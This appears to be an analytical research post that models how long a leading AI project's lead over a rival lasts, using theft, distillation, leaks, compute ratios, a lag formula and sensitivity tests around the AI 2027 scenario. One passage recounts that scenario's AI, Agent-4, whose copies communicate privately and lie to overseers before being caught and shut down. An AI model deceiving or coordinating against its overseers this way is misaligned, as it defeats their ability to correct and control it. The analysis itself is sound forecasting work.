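| January 2027 | 3 | About 3 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | About 1.5 months |
| September 2027, race ending | 50 | About 1.3 months |

If DeepCent had run the stolen Agent-2 without improving it, its AI would have kept multiplying its research speed by 3x, while OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 4x in March to 10x in June and 25x in August. DeepCent instead reaches 10x by August because it trains the stolen model further and keeps receiving algorithmic secrets from spies.

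An early theft also makes it easier for the thief to keep up afterwards, because in Dean's forecast the leader devotes a growing share of its chips to research during 2027, which makes its research harder for a smaller project to match. Theft therefore keeps the thief close to the leader for longest when multipliers are small, but the immediate gain in speed is larger later. China's leaders face this choice in the story because they expect only one chance to steal a model. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk that OpenBrain improves its security first.

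### Theft as a reset

Let the gap be the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. Stealing the leader's newest model cuts the gap to nearly zero. The thief then follows the same path as the leader but more slowly, because it has fewer chips, and each month it covers only k months of the leader's progress:

gap t months after the theft = (1 − k) × t

The formula works even if AI speeds up research at both projects, as long as the ratio between their chip stocks stays the same. In it, k is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's if both had equally good AI. The formula already accounts for the follower's AI becoming weaker than the leader's as the gap grows.

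With k at 0.61, the gap grows by 0.39 months every month. DeepCent would be 2.3 months behind in August, six months after the theft, or about 3 months behind if it made no progress in the first month while it got Agent-2 running properly. In the story, it is two months behind. The stolen algorithmic secrets could explain the difference.

The next table shows the largest gap over one year between the leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In the rows with thefts, the first theft happens on day one.

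| Thefts | Largest gap with half the leader's chips (k = 0.61) | Largest gap with a fifth of them (k = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 months | 14.3 months |
| One | 4.7 months | 8.3 months |
| Every six months | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| Every three months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |

A follower that has a fifth of the leader's chips but steals a model every six months stays closer to the leader than one that has half the chips but steals once a year. The number of successful thefts can therefore matter more than the compute ratio, and it is even harder to forecast. One of AI 2027's creators has called it a toss-up whether China would also have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4. With a second theft in August, DeepCent would have started September level with OpenBrain instead of two months behind.

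Each of these thefts closes the gap completely only if the model is still new when it arrives. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain tightens its security so much that a similar theft would take more than three months. A rival two months behind would gain nothing from a model that old, so slowing thieves down can protect a fast-moving leader almost as well as stopping them.

### Training on a rival's outputs

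Companies often make cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A follower can also distill a rival's model, copying some of its skill without having the weights. But the follower still needs its own chips for training, and it can only copy models it has access to.

In early 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

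Later counts are much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026. It attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, compared with an earlier total of about 150,000.

These counts measure how much the companies tried to copy, not how much they gained. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens their development times. They don't estimate by how many months. Their list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 were first released.

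Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy and credits its own design changes, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. According to 李, even OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised the release, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also pointed to a lack of evidence. Still, Moonshot could have both made real advances and copied. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it competes with them.

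*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, warns that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained by distillation. It reads approximate scores off a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points. This looks like a reset followed by a growing gap, but the scores don't show how much distillation affected it.

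A distillation reset also leaves a substantial lag, because the follower has to wait for a release and then train its model. If the leader uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival needs two more months to copy it, distillation can't reduce the rival's lag below five months. Collecting the data can add little to the delay. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

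A leader can therefore make distillation less useful by keeping its best models internal. Anthropic detected no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2. By the time it releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, DeepCent is only about two months behind OpenBrain's internal work.

Followers can also use a rival's model directly for research. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and work on model design. Unlike stealing weights, this gives the follower extra compute, because the model runs on the rival's chips. But the rival can cut off access, and no leader would knowingly rent out hundreds of thousands of research agents to a competitor.

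### Openly released models

When a company publishes a model's weights, every follower can legally run the model. The best open model therefore limits how far behind anyone with enough chips to run it can be. Running an open model can take a lot of chips, since some are as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Open models are now fairly close to closed ones. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American one. It remains 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This comparison excludes any models that the leading companies keep internal.

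The strongest open models are Chinese, so they do little to help a Chinese project that already has them. They help American companies behind the leader more. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers already build products on these models. Ball objected to K3 on the grounds that open releases reduce what frontier developers can earn from their models. If lower earnings mean the leader buys fewer chips, open releases also raise the compute ratio.

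### Can security preserve a lead?

According to the AI Futures Project, algorithmic secrets leak constantly, mostly without espionage. Competitors learn from published papers, conversations with new models and researchers they hire away. The group thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. It expects security to tighten, but not enough to stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028, because many researchers would quit under strict measures such as having to work on a military base without phones.

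Leaked ideas work differently from stolen weights. The follower gets the method but has to train its own model with it. Ideas also arrive continuously, so they act less like a reset than like a steady pull towards the leader. Suppose a fraction ℓ of the gap leaks away each month. Then

monthly change in the gap = (1 − k) − ℓ × gap

and the gap settles at (1 − k)/ℓ. With k at 0.61 and a tenth of the gap leaking each month, it settles at 3.9 months. The AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind, which corresponds to leaks of about 7–13% a month.

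In this calculation, if better security halved the leaks from 10% to 5% a month, the lead would eventually double from 3.9 to 7.8 months, but after half a year it would be only 4.9 months. Stopping every leak would widen it only to 6.2 months by then. The lead can't grow faster than the leader's advantage in research speed allows, so security makes little difference in a takeoff that starts soon and lasts a few months, at least as measured in months of progress.

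Security also slows the leader's research. If it made the leader 39% slower, the leader would be no faster than a follower with k at 0.61, and stopping every leak would gain it nothing. Automation could reduce this slowdown, because a company whose AIs do most of the research needs to trust fewer people with its secrets. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain removes staff who can't get a security clearance and loses little speed.

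Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. If they are about four months behind now, the gap would take more than a year to reach nine months at a k of 0.61, even if all copying stopped. It would take about seven months if the follower had a fifth of the leader's chips and a k of 0.31. A crackdown on copying therefore widens the gap faster when the follower is also short of chips.

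Copying matters more if the leader considers slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States by means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They argue that the current gap is a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up during an American slowdown. If the leader stopped producing anything new to copy, a follower that had been getting half of its progress from copying would need about twice as long to close the gap as it would at its earlier pace.

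## Converting a difference in speed into a lead in months

Suppose DeepCent can no longer steal or copy anything and works at 61% of OpenBrain's speed. The number of months by which DeepCent trails OpenBrain to superintelligence depends on k and on how long OpenBrain takes to reach it.

### The lag formula

Assume that both projects go through the same stages, and that the follower takes longer over each one by the same factor. The leader needs T months to get from its present level to some milestone. The follower first has to reach the leader's present level, which takes it the starting lag. It then needs T/k months for the stretch that the leader covers in T. Subtracting the leader's arrival time from the follower's gives

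lag at the milestone = starting lag + T × (1/k − 1)

As with the gap after a theft, AI can speed up research along the way without changing this result.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence four months later, in December, so T is 4. In the last column, the same progress takes two years.

| k | Source of the figure | Lag if T = 4 months | Lag if T = 24 months |
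|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Half the experiment chips, equal research labour | 3.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 0.61 | Half the experiment chips and half the copies | 4.6 months | 17.5 months |
| 0.50 | Constant returns, or "half the pace" | 6 months | 26 months |
| 0.40 | Ratio of the August multipliers | 8 months | 38 months |

(The first two rows use unrounded values of k.)

The last row probably counts DeepCent's weaker AI twice, because k should again be the follower's speed relative to the leader's when both have equally good AI. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents, a k of 0.4 corresponds to a follower with about 28% of the leader's chips. That is close to Parrack's estimate for actual companies, but well below DeepCent's share, which is half of the leader's chips.

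"Two months behind" is also ambiguous. It could mean that DeepCent needs two months to reach OpenBrain's current level, or that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago. In the second case, DeepCent needs more than two months to reach that level because it progresses more slowly. If k is 0.61, it needs 3.3 months, and its lag at superintelligence rises from 4.6 to 5.9 months.

The AI Futures Project expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028. With T at 4, any k between 0.5 and 0.8 gives a lag in that range. But if OpenBrain kept improving until December 2028, the formula would put DeepCent about 12 months behind by then, so the group's forecast would hold only if leaks, theft or something else kept DeepCent from falling that far behind.

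T is very uncertain. According to *AI 2027*, progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. Applying that range to these four months gives a lag of 2.5 to 15 months at a k of 0.61.

### Shorter leads and wider gaps

A faster takeoff shortens the lead in calendar time but widens the gap in quality between the two projects' AI on any given day. The next table compares the scenario's four-month takeoff with the same path stretched over 24 months. In both cases DeepCent starts two months behind and has a k of 0.61. The multipliers describe the quality of each project's AI, and the approximate ones are interpolated from the scenario's monthly figures.

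| | Four-month takeoff | 24-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers after four months | 2,000 and about 50 | About 40 and 29 |
| Multipliers when the leader reaches superintelligence | 2,000 and about 50 | 2,000 and about 90 |
| Follower's lag at that milestone | 4.6 months | 17.5 months |

In the fast case, DeepCent reaches OpenBrain's August level in October and has two months to improve on it before superintelligence arrives, compared with 22 months in the slow case. If the projects had started at the same level, they would be equally far apart on the day of superintelligence in both cases, because DeepCent would always be 61% of the way through OpenBrain's schedule.

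Arguments about who is ahead often confuse a lead in months with a lead in capability. A lead in months matters for anything that takes calendar time, such as safety testing, negotiating a treaty or pausing. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because projects in a tight race will abandon caution. It also argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, but that advantage depends on how much better the leader's AI is at the time. A very fast takeoff could therefore give the leader a large military advantage and almost no time for safety work.

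A military advantage in cyberattacks mostly requires better AI, but one in drones or robots also requires factories to build them. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, regardless of how good the AI designing the robots is, a 4.6-month head start in production would mean about 460,000 more of them.

### Growing chip stocks, shared ideas and software limits

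The formula assumes that the follower has the same number of chips throughout, or at least that more chips don't speed up its research. This causes little error over four months but a lot over two years. If both projects' chip stocks grow 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean forecasts for the world, s stays at 0.5, but the follower reaches each stage with more chips than the leader had at that stage. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents, its lag is then 3.7 months instead of 4.6 in the four-month takeoff, and 8 months instead of 17.5 in the 24-month one.

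Growth at this rate keeps the lag below about ten months however long the takeoff lasts, because the follower's stock doubles in that time and matches what the leader has now. If export controls froze the follower's stock while the leader's kept growing, the lag after a 24-month takeoff would be 53 months. In a slow takeoff, access to new chips therefore affects the lag more than the starting ratio does.

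Shared ideas also shorten the lead. A theft resets it, and steady leaks hold it near a fixed level. But leaks may become rarer as AI takes over research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once no humans hold the important secrets, because a company can stop its AIs from sharing them more easily than it can stop a whole industry of people.

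If there is a limit to how good software can get, a lead in algorithms is temporary. The leader reaches the limit first, and the follower reaches it some months later with equally good AI. After that, research can't improve either project's software, so they differ only in compute. A follower with half the chips can run half as many copies of the same superintelligence.

### The slowdown ending

A pause shortens a project's lead by roughly the length of the pause. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down after warnings about Agent-4. OpenBrain cuts off private communication between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English.

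The lag formula gives OpenBrain a lead of 3.3 months in October. OpenBrain's AI does not return to Agent-4's October level until January 2028, with a model called Safer-2. Those three months use up nearly the whole lead, which fits well with the story, where the two projects are about level in December. A footnote describes OpenBrain as having "burned their lead".

The US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to pool American chips at OpenBrain. The US has 70% of the world's compute, but OpenBrain gets only 50% because the remaining American chips are in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

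If DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, its research speed (k) falls to 0.31 of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months after the projects were level. The formula then puts DeepCent 8.7 months behind, nearly twice its lag in the race ending. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027*, which slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February, would lengthen the lag to 13–17 months.

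But in the story DeepCent is still "hot on their tails" in April, and by June its new model is superhuman at everything. OpenBrain's safety work could explain part of the difference, but the scenario probably underweights its own compute figures here. If the formula is roughly right, the pooled chips add more months to OpenBrain's lead than the pause takes away. OpenBrain could have had an even longer lead by pooling the chips without pausing. The pause also delays superintelligence by four months compared with the race ending, and OpenBrain uses that time to make its AI safer.

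### When a lead keeps growing

In the lag formula, a follower eventually reaches every milestone. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a leading economy would instead keep pulling away. A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that drives its own growth faster than rivals can catch up.

The model compares two economies by three main gaps: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. (A fourth gap, in ordinary capital, matters when investment is slow.) Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means parity. Once the initial head start has faded, the main equations are:

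yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + p × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + q × technology gap

yearly change in hardware gap = c × hardware gap + m × income gap

If a, b and c are negative, each gap shrinks by itself as the follower imitates and invests. A value of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. The other terms widen the gaps: p is how much a country learns from using AI, q is how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves, and m is how much of its extra income goes into hardware. When use of AI outgrows the available hardware, a further term slows the growth in use.

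Three mechanisms can make the lead grow:

- In an intelligence explosion, a is positive, because better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation.
- In a deployment flywheel, a and b are negative but p × q is greater than a × b. With a and b both at −0.2, the threshold is 0.04, so p and q only have to exceed 0.2 each.
- With a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. Scarce hardware then protects the leader.

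Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs the economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the rest, the lead grew, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

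A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. In this model, whether a lead of a few months lasts depends on the feedback loops, not the lead's length.

The shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the chosen ranges. The value of a is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice of range alone puts an intelligence explosion in 62.5% of the draws. It is therefore unsurprising that 96% of the hundredfold gaps involve one. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software speed survives imitation, a figure Sytsma chose for simplicity.

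In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Strong measures by the follower against the leader's research and hardware, starting when the leader was five times richer, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one.

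Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether the leading country could produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. One argument is that growth might keep accelerating after AI can do all human work, in which case a constant lead in months would become an ever larger lead in output. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader is twice as large when they double every year and 16 times as large when they double every three months. For the leader to have 99% of their combined output, both economies would have to double about every 1.8 months.

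A lead of 4.6 months is a much smaller advantage at the growth rates in *AI 2027*. The scenario's robot economy doubles in about a year in 2028, so the leader would be only 30% larger. However, the scenario describes doubling times of weeks as possible later.

### Why leads may erode

Past technological leads have not lasted. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery and America its dominance in semiconductors because others copied the technology and further improvements became harder to find. Even in the Industrial Revolution, several leading nations kept each other in check.

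Kokotajlo (2019) discusses that example in a post arguing that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. Critics had objected that such a project would need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. A few months later, Kokotajlo found one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and gives an improved version of the argument.

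The compute shares in *AI 2027* give some support to the critics' objection. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, so everyone else has four times as much. If they combined it in one project with equally good AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents imply that the project would do research 2.7 times as fast as OpenBrain. The scenario initially puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, which stays ahead partly because they don't work together.

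DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, seemed to show a lead eroding. It came close to the best American models despite export controls, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. The AI Futures Project disputes the low cost, citing later analysis that put DeepSeek's real costs nearer $1.6 billion than the widely reported $6 million. It credits the company's success to chips bought just before the controls took effect. If that is right, R1 is weak evidence that clever algorithms can make up for a lasting chip shortage, though it still shows that a follower with enough chips can catch up quickly.

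The group thinks that if America enforces its chip controls poorly, it could have a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030. Strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. A takeoff in the 2030s might therefore begin with no American lead, and the starting lag in the formula could even be negative.

Automated research doesn't necessarily favour whoever is ahead when it begins, either. Whitfill questions the argument, made by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others, that self-improving AI would lock in America's lead over China. If the returns to software research, r, are below 1, the follower's speed rises relative to the leader's during the takeoff, even without leaks.

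Catching up may also get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy and more reason to spend money on copying it. RAND's model instead keeps the rate of catch-up constant. Sytsma acknowledges that if the rate rose with the gap, fewer leads would grow, and gaps that would otherwise widen without limit would become very large but stay finite. The model also leaves out most of the ways governments and alliances would respond.

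Even a large lead in AI may not last long enough for the leader to use it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027, when OpenBrain's AI is already far beyond the best human researchers. Yet by 2029 the United States and China are both heavily armed, neither has defeated the other, and their AIs negotiate a deal.

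## Testing which assumptions drive the lead

A sensitivity test starts from a base case, changes one assumption, and records how much the result moves. For a lead in months, the base case can be *AI 2027* in August 2027:

- DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's usable compute (s = 0.5).
- Research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.72, the sum of Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents for experiments (0.40) and copies (0.32).
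- OpenBrain needs four more months to reach superintelligence (T = 4).
- DeepCent starts two months behind and gets no further help from theft or leaks.

DeepCent's relative speed, k, is then 0.61, and it reaches superintelligence 4.6 months after OpenBrain. It started two months behind, and its slower research adds the other 2.6 months.

### Changing the chips and the exponent

The table gives k for different chip stocks and exponents, with the lag at superintelligence in brackets. T and the starting lag stay at their base values.

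| Compute ratio, s | Exponent 0.40 | Exponent 0.72 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 (5.6 months) | 0.31 (10.7 months) | 0.20 (18 months) |
| 0.25 | 0.57 (5.0 months) | 0.37 (8.9 months) | 0.25 (14 months) |
| 0.5 | 0.76 (3.3 months) | 0.61 (4.6 months) | 0.50 (6 months) |
| 0.67 | 0.85 (2.7 months) | 0.75 (3.3 months) | 0.67 (4 months) |

Pooling American chips at OpenBrain corresponds to an s of 0.2 and would lengthen its lead from 4.6 to 10.7 months. (The lead in the slowdown ending is two months shorter because the projects start level there.) An s of 0.25 could describe a DeepCent whose chips are rated at half of OpenBrain's compute but deliver only half of their rated performance.

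The exponent affects the lag much more when the follower has few chips. Raising it from 0.40 to 1 adds only 1.3 months at s = 0.67, but more than 12 months at s = 0.2. Tests that change one input at a time miss this. Starting from the base case, cutting s to 0.2 adds 6.2 months and raising the exponent to 1 adds 1.4 months, but doing both adds 13.4 months, almost twice the sum of the separate effects.

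Different assumptions can also give nearly the same speed. A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips and an exponent of 0.40 has a k of 0.53, and one with half the chips and an exponent of 1 has a k of 0.50. Even a forecaster who could measure a rival's speed perfectly therefore couldn't work out how much chips matter without also knowing how many the rival had.

The test can also start with a result and work out which assumptions would produce it. For OpenBrain to lead by a year, DeepCent's s would have to be about 0.18, or the takeoff would have to last about 15 months instead of four. If only the exponent changed, it would have to rise to 1.8, far above any estimate in the models discussed so far.

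### Ranking the inputs

The ranking depends on whether we change every input by the same percentage or by as much as we are uncertain about it. The next table shows both. The third column shows the effect of making each input 10% worse for the follower, and the last shows the lag over a plausible range.

| Input | Base value | Lag added by a 10% change | Plausible range | Lag over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
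| Compute ratio | 0.5 | 16 days | 0.67 to 0.2 | 3.3 to 10.7 months |
| Combined exponent | 0.72 | 10 days | 0.40 to 1 | 3.3 to 6 months |
| Length of takeoff | 4 months | 8 days | 0.8 to 20 months | 2.5 to 14.9 months |
| Access to the leader's models (starting lag) | 2 months | 6 days | Another theft after two months, to no theft of Agent-2 | 1.3 to 12.5 months |
| Elasticity of substitution | ρ = 0 | None | ρ from 0 to −0.4 | 4.6 months |

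The compute ratio affects the lead more than any other input changed by the same percentage. How much compute each side concentrates in one project therefore matters more than small errors in any of the other inputs.

Takeoff length and access to the leader's models rank higher when we use plausible ranges, because so little is known about them. The range for takeoff length comes from *AI 2027*, which allows for progress up to five times faster or slower than in the story. For access, the shortest lag assumes that DeepCent steals OpenBrain's newest model halfway through the four months. The longest assumes that DeepCent never stole Agent-2 and was still six months behind in February, ten months before OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

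Part of the effect of takeoff length on the lag comes from assuming that neither project adds chips. If both projects' chip stocks grow 2.25-fold a year, takeoffs of 0.8 to 20 months give lags of 2.4 to 7.5 months. The range of compute ratios then gives lags of 2.8 to 7.9 months, so the two inputs matter about equally. Which one to focus on also depends on the question, because governments can change the compute ratio through mergers and export controls but can't choose how difficult the research is technically.

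The combined exponent is much discussed, but over its whole range it affects the lead less than the other three assumptions do. It matters much more if the follower has only a fifth of the leader's chips.

#### Why the elasticity hardly changes the gap

If returns are constant and the leader has 900 times the labour of its human staff, lowering ρ from 0 to −0.4 cuts its research speed to about a sixth. A follower with half the chips slows by the same factor, so k doesn't change.

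The elasticity determines what happens when labour becomes plentiful relative to experiments. The ratio of labour to experiments changes in the same way at both projects if they have equally good AI and divide their chips the same way.

The cancellation is incomplete if the penalty for parallel work applies only to labour. With a λ of 0.6 and the same 900-fold increase in labour, k falls from 0.57 to 0.52 over this range of ρ. The lag rises only from 5.0 to 5.7 months, while the leader's multiplier falls from 7.7x to 3.6x.

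But the elasticity can also affect the lag by changing how long the takeoff lasts. If a lower ρ made the leader's research three times slower throughout, a four-month takeoff would last twelve months. The follower's lag would then rise from 4.6 to 9.8 months even though k stayed the same. A forecaster who changes the elasticity should therefore recalculate T as well.

#### Inputs that change together

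Some combinations of inputs are more plausible than others. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations have a takeoff that speeds up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project reports that this share is 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The share is higher partly because the model assumes a link between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly its research taste improves.

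If that link is real, an early takeoff would tend to be short, so the follower would have little time to fall further behind. Kokotajlo isn't sure it is, partly because he thinks a later takeoff should be extremely fast, given how many chips will have accumulated by then. If so, a forecaster who expects a late takeoff should combine a small T with the chip shares that result from Chinese manufacturing by that date.

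### What the published sensitivity analyses cover

Takeoff modelers have run many tests of their own, but these concern the leading project or AI progress as a whole. A parameter that shifts the arrival date of superintelligence by years may not affect a follower's relative speed.

The date of full coding automation in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier than the one before. METR found that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's date moved five years later, to 2034, when the doubling time was constant rather than shrinking. Using the shorter doubling time of recent models (about four months) brought it back to 2030.

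Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project in 2026 added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, but none describes a second project.

The length of takeoff in the model is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and less sensitive to how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute. For a follower, the second parameter matters more, because it directly determines how much research speed the follower loses by having fewer chips.

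METR's simpler model shows the same pattern. The date when AI automates 99% of AI research depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Even fairly steep diminishing returns (a β of 0.9) delay the date only from 2032 to 2034. Labour's share of research output has little effect on the date, because automation increases research labour while companies add chips. This doesn't hold for a follower, because it gets fewer chips.

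Forethought separately varies the initial speed-up, the returns to software research (r) and the distance to software's limits. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. A higher r makes progress accelerate for longer, and more distant limits let it continue to a higher level. The exponent on parallel labour, which Forethought labels "less important", affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

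| Parameter | Published effect | Effect on a follower with half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whether longer time horizons get easier to reach (AI Futures Model) | Moves full coding automation by up to 21 years | None on k |
| How quickly improvements get harder to find (METR) | One of the two largest effects on the date | None on k while software is equally good |
| Labour's share of research output, 12% to 35% (METR) | Small effect on the date | k from 0.58 to 0.67 |
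| Initial speed-up (Forethought) | Doubling it halves the length of the explosion | None on k, but T halves |
| Exponent on parallel labour, 0.15 to 0.6 (Forethought) | Less important than the other three | k from 0.81 to 0.44 |

The right-hand column applies each model's equations to a second project. The calculation for METR's model assumes equal human staffs and a combined exponent of 0.9, the middle of METR's range. The one for Forethought's model assumes that labour and experiments keep equal weights and that the penalty for parallel work applies to both. In the base case, the lag is 2.9 months with a k of 0.81 and 7.2 months with a k of 0.44. Of the four parameters in Forethought's simulations, only the one that matters least there changes k when both projects have equally good software.

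Forethought also tested two structural changes to its model. If the model assumes that better software requires training new AI systems from scratch, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises slightly, from 17% to 19%. If AI speeds up research gradually before automating all of it, the chance rises to 32%, probably because this version also assumes higher returns and more distant limits. Every run sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so the simulations don't test how much the results depend on it.

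Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online version of Davidson's 2023 model. The online version includes the results of 10,000 random draws and a report on which parameters matter most, based on what Epoch AI calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. A user could enter a smaller chip stock but could not model two competing projects at once.

### Titotal's criticism of hand-chosen parameters

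In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published the best-known criticism of the modelling behind *AI 2027*. Titotal argued that the forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives followed mainly from assumptions the forecasters had chosen by hand, with little support from data or theory. Lifland and colleagues made that forecast with a separate model from the one behind the multipliers.

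One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1, and so on. All the doublings together take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months no matter where it starts. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still in 2026.

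The forecasters had given the 10% no range of uncertainty. Titotal also found that a second version of the model did not directly use the curve fitted to benchmark scores in its write-up. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves, which Lifland described as informed by the curve. Titotal then drew six curves, all defensible from the same few data points, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

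*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* accepts some of this criticism. The forecasters had paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. Fixing that bug moved the median date by nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

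They agreed that many curves fit the data but rejected the wider conclusion, arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. They also defended the accelerating curve. An AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend must accelerate if AI is to reach that point with finite compute. They thought they should have given such curves more than their original weight of 45%.

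That argument supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't support the 10%, and the Reddit user's test shows how much depended on that figure. The forecasters' more general defence is stronger, because publishing the model and its code allowed other people to find the errors. Still, the corrections moved the median by 27 months, about six times the base-case lead, so the dates don't deserve much trust.

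The lead doesn't depend on the parameters titotal criticised, because none of them appears in the lag formula. A two-year delay would change the lead only indirectly, through each side's chips, the length of the takeoff and how far behind the follower was when the takeoff began.

But the lag formula also has hand-chosen parameters. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll, the median answer was that researchers would keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. The two lowered this figure to 40%. Without this adjustment, the combined exponent would be 0.54 and the lag would be 3.8 months instead of 4.6, so the adjustment changes the lead by less than a month.

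Testing extreme values also shows that the lag formula becomes less reliable as the follower's chip stock shrinks, because the base case leaves out shared ideas. If both projects have equal chips, the lag stays at two months, which makes sense. If DeepCent has a thousandth of OpenBrain's chips, the formula puts it 48 years behind, but published research and openly released models would let it catch up much sooner.

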